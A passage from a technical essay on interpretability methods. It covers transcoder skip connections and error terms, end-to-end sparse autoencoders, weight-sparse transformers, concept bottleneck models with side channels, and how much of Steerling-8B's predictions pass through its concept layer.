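Paulo and colleagues argue that the skip spares the sparse units from redundantly reproducing a linear map, so they can represent the more important features. Another good argument for the skip is that it can't perform a nonlinear step, such as checking that two conditions hold at once. Circuit-tracing methods can also include it. If an earlier feature writes in direction v and a later one reads in direction w, the skip contributes wᵀW_skip v to their connection. But this doesn't explain in words what the matrix as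 a whole does. Paulo and colleagues left that analysis for future work.

They also note that adding the identity matrix to W_skip turns the transcoder into one for the residual stream. The identity matrix passes the stream on unchanged, as the model's own skip connection does.

Later work kept the linear skip. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses the same equation in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M and likewise leaves the skip for later study. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) tests skip transcoders whose sparse units can only be on or off. A unit's strength therefore can't carry extra information, but the skip can still pass on continuous values.

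### What the sparse features miss

A transcoder also leaves out some of the original computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made this missing part explicit in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in these transcoders reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones. They then replaced all of a language model's feed-forward blocks with these features.

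Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active at a time on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active and an error of 21.7%. Errors build up when one imperfect layer feeds the next. With every feed-forward block replaced, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

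To study a single prompt, they add the missing part back. For each layer and token position,

true output = output of the sparse features + error

They also fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. The adjusted model then reproduces the original output exactly. Its attribution graph shows how the input tokens, features and errors influence other features and the output. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph can't show where their values came from.

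The transcoder's error depends on the input, so across prompts it is a path around the sparse features. This path comes from the transcoder's imperfect approximation. The language model couldn't have learned to send information through it, because the model had finished training before anyone fitted the transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the errors leave unexplained. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. For one representative prompt, they give these values for transcoders with 10 million features:

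| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Error nodes therefore account for 39% of the influence on the output in the first graph and 63% in the second. These are shares of path strength, regardless of whether a contribution raises or lowers an output, so removing the errors would not necessarily change the output by the same percentages.

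The replacement scores differ far more than the completeness scores because every step along a path adds another chance to reach an error node. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If each step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported values.

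People usually see a graph after an algorithm has removed its less influential nodes, and this pruning leaves more unexplained. For a prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

The errors can also hide the most important part of the computation. In one test, the user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware in a prompt with scrambled capitalization and misspelled words. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

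A graph without any errors would still have gaps, because the features replace only the feed-forward blocks and the attention patterns stay fixed. When Claude correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer to the letter B in the question. It didn't show how the model had found the correct option, because that depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to.

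### The same output by a different route

When an SAE's output replaces the residual stream at every position, no path bypasses the SAE. Later layers receive only its reconstruction, which they may process differently from the original activation.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. An ordinary SAE minimizes the squared difference between the original activation and its copy, plus a penalty on active features. Braun and colleagues instead trained an "end-to-end" SAE to preserve the model's final predictions:

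loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ · (sum of feature activations)

Here y is the original distribution over next tokens, ŷ is the distribution with the SAE in place, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The language model's weights stayed fixed.

Matching a network's output can conflict with reconstructing its activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the final output is 2a₁ + a₂. The activations (3, 1) and (0, 7) both give an output of 7. An SAE trained only to match the output could therefore replace the first with the second, which may need only one active feature. The squared reconstruction error would be 3² + 6² = 45, but this loss doesn't penalize it.

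A third version of the SAE also had to keep activations in all the later layers close to their original values. For the SAEs placed before layer 6, Braun and colleagues compared three with similar effects on the model's predictions:

| Training goal | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
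| Preserve the final output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve the final output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With equal numbers of active features, both new versions increased the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. However, the version trained only on the output had much larger errors in the activations of every later layer. Its features also changed considerably when the researchers retrained it from another random start. Evidently, many sets of features can produce nearly the same predictions through different intermediate activations.

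Adding the penalty on later activations largely solved both problems. Reconstruction errors in the later layers became very similar to those of the ordinary SAE, and the features became consistent between runs. Automated interpretability scores were no worse than for ordinary SAEs, but the new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary SAE training. In this experiment, the optimization pressure acted on the SAE, whose training objective rewarded the right answer more than the original way of reaching it.

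*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the general problem to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. Ameisen and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by requiring their transcoders to match the output of every feed-forward block as closely as possible. But an early feature can help produce the outputs of many later blocks, which creates another possible shortcut.

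Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B. A transcoder could use a separate feature for each of A, B and C. If A is enough to predict B and C, a single early feature could write all three. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty for each feature levels off at a fixed maximum, however many layers the feature writes to. Three strongly active features could therefore incur three times the penalty of one, so training would favour the single-feature shortcut.

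*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates such a failure in a small model that computes logical functions by a known method. The transcoder can represent a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. Its explanation matches the model's behaviour but omits the intermediate steps.

Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible example in a larger model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in layer 1. This made the graph easier to read and removed repetition, but hid a series of steps in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model also goes through those steps, the simpler graph describes it incorrectly.

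Researchers tested the adjusted replacement models by changing activations in them and in the original model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew over later layers, so the graphs predict nearby effects better than distant ones.

### Making nearly all the weights sparse

A network that is sparse throughout has less dense computation for a sparse layer to miss. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such models on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit during training until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point where a block reads from or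 writes to the residual stream, and at several points inside the block.

The study compared sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing the activation of each node outside the circuit with that node's average over the training data. Among models with the same overall prediction loss, circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense ones.

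The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the position where the string must close. Only 41 connections, including those 9, link the circuit's main parts to the whole network.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the circuit's small size, because the prediction was about the model before anything was removed.

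Gao and colleagues' models contain a dense table that uses only the latest token to adjust the probability of each possible next token. The table bypasses every sparse block, but it can pass on at most 11 bits of information because the vocabulary has 2,048 tokens. They added it because it is easy to interpret and so the sparse weights don't have to memorize common pairs of tokens.

The residual stream need not be sparse, though each neuron can read or write only a few of its values. Sparsity also does not remove information carried by the strength of an activation. In the bracket circuit, for example, one value indicates whether text is outside a list, inside a list or inside a nested list. In more complex tasks, some features are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

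The dense table and these mixed features are both subject to optimization pressure, because training can use them to lower the loss. Finding the circuits adds a separate risk. The search algorithm looks for a small set of nodes that can do the task when all other nodes are fixed at their averages, but the full model may do the task differently. Gao and colleagues found that removing the selected nodes severely damaged performance, which shows that the model depends on them. But their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts instead of averages.

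*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduces the main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. This weakens the case for treating a small circuit as an explanation of the full model, although the prediction about nested lists was still successful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of circuits and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an understandable role, far more than in dense models.

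The main disadvantage of sparse models is the computation they need, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do this at about 989 trillion operations per second, but its other circuits, which handle scattered weights better, run at only about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

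They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every attention and feed-forward block. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. The method lets researchers study a dense model without retraining it, but the bridges bring back approximation error, since the sparse model may not reproduce all of the dense model's computation.

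## What happens when a concept layer has a side channel?

Designers choose what each unit of a concept layer represents before training, whereas researchers have to work out what a sparse layer's units represent afterward. The chosen concepts may leave out something the task needs, so many designers add a side channel around the layer.

### The model without a side channel

A concept bottleneck model has the form

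ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the input x into concept values and f turns those values into the prediction ŷ. *Concept Bottleneck Models* compares three ways to train it. Independent training fits g to the concept labels and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true labels. Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to g's outputs. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimize

task loss + λ · concept loss

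The paper tested these methods on knee X-rays, with 10 concepts and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3, and on the benchmark of 200 bird species with 112 concepts:

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The concept layer did not hurt performance on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy on the birds, and joint training recovered more than half of the drop. But joint training also lets the task loss change the concept values, so leakage may account for some of the recovery.

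Correcting two concepts by hand lowered the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a model trained with λ = 0.01, which gave the concept labels little weight, corrections slightly increased the error.

The paper also considered a direct connection from x to the prediction, but warned that it would interfere with such corrections. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray looks like a bone spur, and a radiologist sets that concept to "absent". The side channel still carries a signal computed from the shadow, so the model may keep predicting severe arthritis.

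### Incomplete concepts

The usual reason to accept this drawback is concept incompleteness. Mahinpei and colleagues built a simple case in which the answer is "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions hold. Each condition holds half the time, but only the first two have labels. These two determine the answer when they agree, but the third determines it when they differ, so a predictor that receives only the two true labels can be right at most 75% of the time.

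Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. A network given the true labels for two concepts scored 0.875, the best possible score with that information. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model with the same two concepts scored 0.999 because information about the third condition leaked into the concepts' continuous values.

The task loss doesn't specify what information each unit should carry, so an unlabelled unit added to capture the missing condition didn't do so consistently across training runs. It sometimes carried information about the labelled conditions instead.

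Counting can sometimes show that a set of concepts is incomplete. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) includes a task with 256 classes of celebrity faces and only six yes-or-no concepts. Six such concepts have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so a fixed predictor that received only the true concept labels could output at most 64 of the classes.

Whether the bird benchmark's 112 concepts are complete depends on which labels researchers use. Most researchers give every bird of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, trained a simple classifier on these labels alone, and it identified every species correctly. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, instead used the labels one worker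 had assigned to each photograph, and their best classifier reached only 37.5% accuracy.

The species labels and the workers' labels agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. A bird can be labeled as having a striped tail because of its species, even when the tail is out of view, and a network can then predict that label only from cues to the species. Concept accuracy far above 82% on species labels, such as the 95% that Saralajew and colleagues measured, therefore partly reflects species recognition. They don't treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the workers made mistakes and a photograph contains finer evidence than yes-or-no labels.

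### Designs for the side channel

All the designs below compute concept values c and a side-channel value z from the same input, then combine them:

ŷ = f(c, z)

They differ in the form of z and in how readable f is.

In **concept residual models**, z is a vector of unlabelled numbers and f is usually a neural network. Opsahl and Antun built one version that adds the earlier activations to the later ones and another that appends them, matching the two forms of skip connection. They aimed for accuracy with little training data, not interpretability, and their models generally beat both concept bottleneck models and ordinary networks.

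**Hybrid post-hoc models.** Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a trained network that turns each input into an embedding e, a vector of activations. They find a direction in the embedding for each concept and use the input's position along it as the concept score. They then fit a sparse linear predictor to the scores, freeze it, and train a linear side channel on the remaining error:

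ŷ = w·c + r·e + b

This order gives the concept layer the head start that a bypass usually has. On CIFAR-100, with 170 concepts, accuracy was 70.1% for the original network, 52.0% for the concept predictor alone, and 68.0% for the concept predictor with the side channel. The side channel mostly changed predictions where the concept predictor had low confidence.

However, both terms are linear functions of e, so their sum is a single linear classifier on the embedding. The concept weights are one way of dividing up that classifier, and deleting a concept weight leaves any related signal in r.

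Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained classifiers on misleading images, such as tables that always appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without one. Deleting the misleading concept's weight and scaling up the others raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without the side channel, but by only 5.8 with it. In a second experiment, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to delete, and the gains were nearly the same, at 9.9 points without the side channel and 9.4 with it.

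*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested the same kind of side channel on datasets where correcting concepts had worked poorly. The side channel improved average accuracy slightly and had no significant effect on how much the corrections helped.

**Concept embedding models.** Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute two vectors from the input for each concept i, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. The model estimates a probability pᵢ that the concept is present and mixes the vectors accordingly:

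zᵢ = pᵢ · zᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ) · zᵢ⁻(x)

The final predictor receives the mixtures. Setting pᵢ to 1 by hand selects the "present" vector, but that vector still varies with the input, so the vectors can carry information that bypasses the probabilities even if someone sets every probability by hand. To make corrections more effective, training randomly replaces some probabilities with the true labels.

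Saralajew and colleagues tested whether the probabilities account for this model's predictions. They trained a linear classifier to identify species from the concept scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's own:

| Model | Labels used | Model's accuracy | From concept scores alone | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept embedding | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 |
| Concept embedding | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 |
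| Concept bottleneck | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 |

The concept bottleneck model has no side channel, so its small gaps probably come from differences in how the two predictors trained. The larger gaps in the concept embedding model are harder to explain that way. A linear classifier given the model's vectors nearly matched or slightly exceeded the model's accuracy.

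They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. This changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, by only 0.034 on average, so a person watching the scores would have missed most of the effect.

**Rule selectors** apply a logical rule to the concepts, such as "red and round, but not striped", and use the side channel to determine the rule. A rule can require a concept to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), a network generates a new rule for each input. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), the network selects a rule from a learned rulebook, which people can inspect in advance.

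Even a rulebook with only two rules can allow a complete bypass. Suppose the rules are "yes if the object is red" and "yes if the object is not red". Exactly one of them gives "yes" for any object. A selector that has already computed the answer from the image can choose whichever rule produces it, so the object's colour doesn't affect the outcome. Anyone can read both rules, and the side channel carries only one bit, but one bit is enough to convey a yes-or-no answer.

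### Measuring reliance by switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, express all of these designs in one equation:

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z)

The sum runs over all values of c and z. The three factors are the concept function, the side-channel function and the task function. If a model computes single values for c and z instead of probabilities, the sum reduces to one evaluation of the task function.

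The model uses the normal calculation by default. In bottleneck mode, p(z) replaces p(z|x), so the side channel no longer depends on the input and only the concepts can carry information to the prediction. This shows how well the concepts predict without the side channel, whereas the test suggested by the cut criterion is to hold the bottleneck fixed and vary the input to find a bypass.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same prediction. If the prediction stays the same in bottleneck mode for 600 of 1,000 test images, the SIS is 60%.

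Debot and Marra use this example to show how precisely a test set measures the score, but the interval they give, 58% to 62%, is too narrow. They rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that the measured share differs from the true one by ε or more to at most 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of test cases. Setting this to 5% gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

The 95% interval is therefore 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of ±2 points would take about 4,600 test cases.

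The SIS also needs a baseline. Suppose a model labels 80% of faces "young" in default mode and every face "young" in bottleneck mode. Its SIS is 80%, even though the concepts contribute nothing in bottleneck mode. The score also ignores changes in confidence that don't alter the prediction.

The choice of p(z) also affects the results. For models trained without a penalty on side-channel use, Debot and Marra replaced a vector z with its average over the training data. The task function may never have received an input like that average, so some predictions may have changed because the input was unfamiliar. The penalized models learned their replacement value during training, which gave them an advantage in this comparison.

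### What accuracy-trained models do

Debot and Marra tested models on two datasets. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled with attributes such as "blond hair". The models had to predict whether a person was male, young or attractive, using the other attributes as concepts. These concepts are incomplete for this task. In MNIST-Addition, the models had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identify each digit, so they are complete.

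The SIS can't detect leakage, so the researchers tried to limit it by rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 and keeping the task loss from changing the concept predictor. Opsahl and Antun's results show why limiting leakage matters. They made tiny changes to bird photographs given to a concept bottleneck model with no side channel. For 57.4% of the test images, they could change the predicted species without changing any yes-or-no concept prediction.

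The models that Debot and Marra trained for accuracy alone had low SIS values, meaning they relied substantially on their side channels. This happened even with concept residual and concept embedding models on MNIST-Addition, where the digits fully determine the sum and the models' neural predictors could have computed it from them.

This fits the earlier finding that training rewards the right answer regardless of the path that produces it. The side channel also had an advantage because the task loss could train it directly but not the concept predictor. It may also have compensated for misread digits, since even a complete set of concepts determines the answer only if the model predicts them correctly.

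The researchers then added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes:

loss = task loss + α · concept loss + β · D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction)

D measures how far apart the two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On MNIST-Addition, the models with neural predictors kept their high accuracy with little reliance on the side channel. On CelebA, stronger penalties generally raised the SIS and somewhat reduced accuracy, as one would expect when the concepts are incomplete.

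### A readable last step can require a bypass

Models with a simple final step did much worse on MNIST-Addition. A linear layer could be accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both. Debot and Marra explain this with exclusive-or (XOR), where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present:

| c₁ | c₂ | Answer | z₁: only c₁ present | z₂: only c₂ present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
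| 0 | 0 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 |

A linear predictor outputs "yes" when ac₁ + bc₂ + d is positive. The two "yes" rows require a + d > 0 and b + d > 0, which add up to a + b + 2d > 0. The two "no" rows require d ≤ 0 and a + b + d ≤ 0, which add up to a + b + 2d ≤ 0. No weights can satisfy both, so the predictor gets at most three of the four rows right.

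The concepts contain everything the task needs, but the predictor can't combine them. If the side channel supplies z₁ and z₂, the predictor only has to add them and answer "yes" when the total exceeds ½. That last step is easy to understand, but it gives both concepts a weight of zero, so correcting either one by hand changes nothing. The difficult part of the computation now happens in the unlabelled network that computes z.

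A designer might choose a linear predictor because people can read its weights. Debot and Marra distinguish this functional interpretability, where people can understand the final formula, from representation interpretability, where the prediction depends only on quantities people can understand. XOR shows that pursuing functional interpretability can undermine representation interpretability. Checking whether the side channel contains information missing from the concepts wouldn't reveal the problem, because z₁ and z₂ contain no such information.

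The same obstacle arises in MNIST-Addition because the linear model has a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum. The output for "the sum is 9" must be "yes" for 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 but "no" for 4 + 4 and 5 + 5, which is XOR again. A different output rule would remove the obstacle. If the digits are a and b, the model can give each possible sum s the score

2s(a + b) − s²

and choose the sum with the highest score. Each score is linear in the digits, and the highest one is always at s = a + b. A readable linear layer could therefore add the digits without a side channel if the sums competed with one another instead of each having its own threshold.

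Another option is to use a more powerful predictor that people can still read. The rulebook model could in principle do the addition by combining several rules, but it failed to learn suitable ones. When Debot and Marra supplied enough rules from a decision tree trained on the true concepts, the model came close to perfect accuracy and independence.

### Effects on weights and corrections

On CelebA, the penalty barely reduced the linear model's accuracy. The most accurate version trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate version without it.

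Without the penalty, though, many of the ten largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unlabelled side-channel units. With the penalty, the large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair", and the concepts' share of the total weight rose considerably.

These weights are weaker evidence than the SIS because multiplying a side-channel unit's activation by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the unit look less important. The concepts are always 0 or 1, so their weights are easier to compare with one another than with the side channel's.

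The penalty also made correcting concepts more effective. When Debot and Marra replaced predicted concepts with their true values in random order, accuracy improved more in the penalized models. In a linear model, correcting a concept changes the score by that concept's weight, which may be too little to change the prediction if the side channel contributes a large amount in the opposite direction. But successful corrections don't prove that a model is independent of the side channel, because it can respond well to its concepts and still get a lot of information from that channel.

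*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the concepts and the side channel as statistically dependent, so correcting a concept also updates the side-channel values related to it.

### Why dropout has a weaker effect

A simpler method, side-channel dropout, sets the whole side channel to zero at random during training, so the predictor has to learn to predict without it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that more frequent dropout made models rely more on their concepts, as measured by a score that divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. However, models with a dropout rate of 0.1 lost this benefit once the researchers removed about 40% of the concepts.

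Debot and Marra tested dropout on a concept residual model with CelebA. Dropout raised the SIS, but less than their penalty did, and only up to the point where further gains would have reduced accuracy. They also tried giving the concepts a predictor with its own loss and letting the side channel add to that predictor's output, which helped only slightly.

Dropout trains the model to do well without the side channel, but doesn't discourage it from using the side channel when it's available. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time with the side channel and 80% of the time without it. Its answers with and without the channel must then differ on at least 5% of inputs. If the concept-only predictions don't improve, the model can only eliminate this difference by getting more answers wrong when it uses the side channel. The penalty on disagreement encourages the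 model to do this, but dropout doesn't.

The comparison may also understate dropout's effectiveness. A model trained with dropout learns to handle a vector of zeros. If bottleneck mode gave it the average vector instead, as it did for other models trained without the penalty, that unfamiliar input could have changed some of its predictions.

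## How much of a language model's prediction passes through its concept layer?

An image classifier with a concept layer typically chooses among a few hundred classes at most, but a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every position. No list of labelled concepts covers all the information needed for that choice, so designers usually add a side channel that bypasses the concept layer. The labelled concepts may then contribute little to the prediction.

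Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has far more concepts than earlier models of this kind. It is an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which starts from a block of 64 hidden tokens and fills them in over many steps.

### The concept module

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling's concept module, which sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. At each position, the transformer produces a final hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The module passes on a sum of three parts:

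h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which have labels. A small network reads h and estimates the probability kᵢ that each concept applies. Each concept also has a learned vector Kᵢ, its embedding, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The second part, û, works the same way for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model develops without labels. The third part is the residual, which makes up the difference:

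ε = h − k̂ − û

To get the labels, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into concepts. Guide Labs trained a smaller model on the results and used that model to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages.

The output layer is linear. It gives each token y a score, called a logit, by multiplying h̄ by a weight vector W_y. The logit therefore splits into three parts as well:

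logit of y = W_y·k̂ + W_y·û + W_y·ε

This split is exact, and the first two terms divide further into one number for each concept.

### Why the module restricts nothing

Substituting the definition of ε into the sum gives

h̄ = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

The output layer receives exactly what it would have received without the module. Replacing all 135,000 concept embeddings in the finished model with random numbers would make the first two parts of the sum meaningless, but the residual would change by the opposite amount, so the model would assign every token the same probability as before. The residual makes the sum exact, like the error terms that Ameisen and colleagues add to their sparse features.

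By the cut criterion, Steerling's concept module is not a bottleneck. An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), was a bottleneck because it passed only k̂ + û to the output layer, which forced every prediction to go through a known or unknown concept.

### How training moves work into the concepts

With the residual in place, the concept embeddings don't affect the prediction loss, so only other parts of the training procedure can make the model use the concepts.

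One is dropout on the residual, at a rate of 10% in the main training run and 30% in a later stage called mid-training. When dropout removes part of ε, the sum no longer equals h, and the model has to rely more on its concepts. As with side-channel dropout in image models, though, the model can still use the residual whenever it's available.

The concept loss ties the known concepts to their labels. A label covers a whole passage, usually of about 150 tokens, and doesn't say which tokens express the concept. The loss therefore compares the label with the probability that the concept appears at least once:

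1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's probabilities at the passage's hidden tokens. A hundred tokens at 0.05 each give a combined value of 0.994, as does a single token at 0.994 with the rest at zero. The loss is the same in both cases, so a lot of information could leak through the values at individual tokens.

A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to fill in what the known ones miss. Their target is h − k̂*, where k̂* is the known part computed from the true labels. If the unknown part matched this target and the model predicted every label correctly, the residual would be zero. An independence loss discourages the unknown part from duplicating the known part by penalizing the covariance between them, which detects only linear relationships.

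Teacher forcing also limits leakage. It replaces k̂ with k̂* for a random share of the training examples, and because k̂* comes from the labels, it can't pick up extra information from the prediction loss. The share starts at 100%, falls to 50% in the main run and reaches zero in mid-training. When Madsen and colleagues lowered it to zero early in a smaller model's training, accuracy didn't change. But a language model rated how well each concept's top tokens matched its name, and that rating stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the share stayed at 50%.

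Training also replaces the unknown part with its target, h − k̂*. When it replaces both parts, the replacements add up to h. At the start of the main run, it always replaces both, so the output layer trains on the full hidden state, as in an ordinary language model.

### The reported share

To measure how much the model uses its concepts, Madsen and colleagues compare the sizes of the three parts of a logit:

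concept share = (|W_y·k̂| + |W_y·û|) / (|W_y·k̂| + |W_y·û| + |W_y·ε|)

They average this over predictions on text the model did not train on. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), put the share at over 84%. The later paper gives it for each stage of training:

| Stage | Concept share | Independence loss (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the main run | 85.1% | 1.91 |
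| After mid-training | 87.6% | 1.55 |
| After training to follow instructions | 89.3% | 2.86 |

The share rose in mid-training even though the model could now use only its 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position. The higher dropout rate on the residual may have helped, but several other settings changed at the same time.

These figures count both known and unknown concepts, so the 84% includes contributions from concepts without labels. People have to name the unknown concepts afterwards by looking at which tokens each one promotes. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score computed from the embeddings, most unknown concepts fell around 0.20 to 0.30, while known ones centred around 0.35 to 0.45.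 A language model that read each concept's top tokens rated both groups about equally crisp.

The share also grew with scale. Madsen and colleagues trained a series of smaller models with the same kind of module and fitted two curves to the results, one using only total computation and the other treating model size and amount of data separately.

| Curve | Variance explained | Share at unlimited scale | Predicted for Steerling-8B | Measured |
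| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation only | 50% | 100% | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| Size and data | 88% | 86.4% | 84.4% | 87.6% |

Under the first curve, the residual would eventually stop mattering. The second fits much better and levels off, with a 90% interval of 85.2% to 88.2% for the limit. This suggests that a larger model trained the same way would still have a substantial residual. The 89.3% after instruction training is above this range, though, so the limit may depend on the training stage.

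### Large parts that cancel

The concept share is calculated from the absolute values of the parts that sum to a logit. Suppose the known, unknown and residual parts are 3, −2 and 1. The concept share is (3 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 1) = 5/6, or 83%, but the logit is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so the residual supplies half of it.

If the known part rose from 3 to 13 and the unknown part fell from −2 to −12, with the residual still at 1, the logit would still be 2, but the concept share would rise to 25/26, or 96%. The independence loss penalizes this cancellation when the two parts vary in opposite directions from token to token. Instruction training raised both the concept share and the independence loss, so cancellation could account for some of the increase in share. That explanation doesn't work for mid-training, where the independence loss fell.

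There is a second problem, because a prediction depends on the differences between logits and not on their sizes. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens:

| Token | Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Concept share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 91% |
| B | 6 | 4 | −1 | 9 | 91% |

The concepts add 10 to the logits of both tokens, so they don't affect the choice between them. The residual alone raises A's probability from 50% to 88%.

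The metric can also understate the concept layer's role, since a residual that adds the same amount to every logit lowers the concept share without affecting any prediction. It is therefore a poor substitute for removing the residual and checking what changes, which is the idea behind Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score.

### Removing the residual

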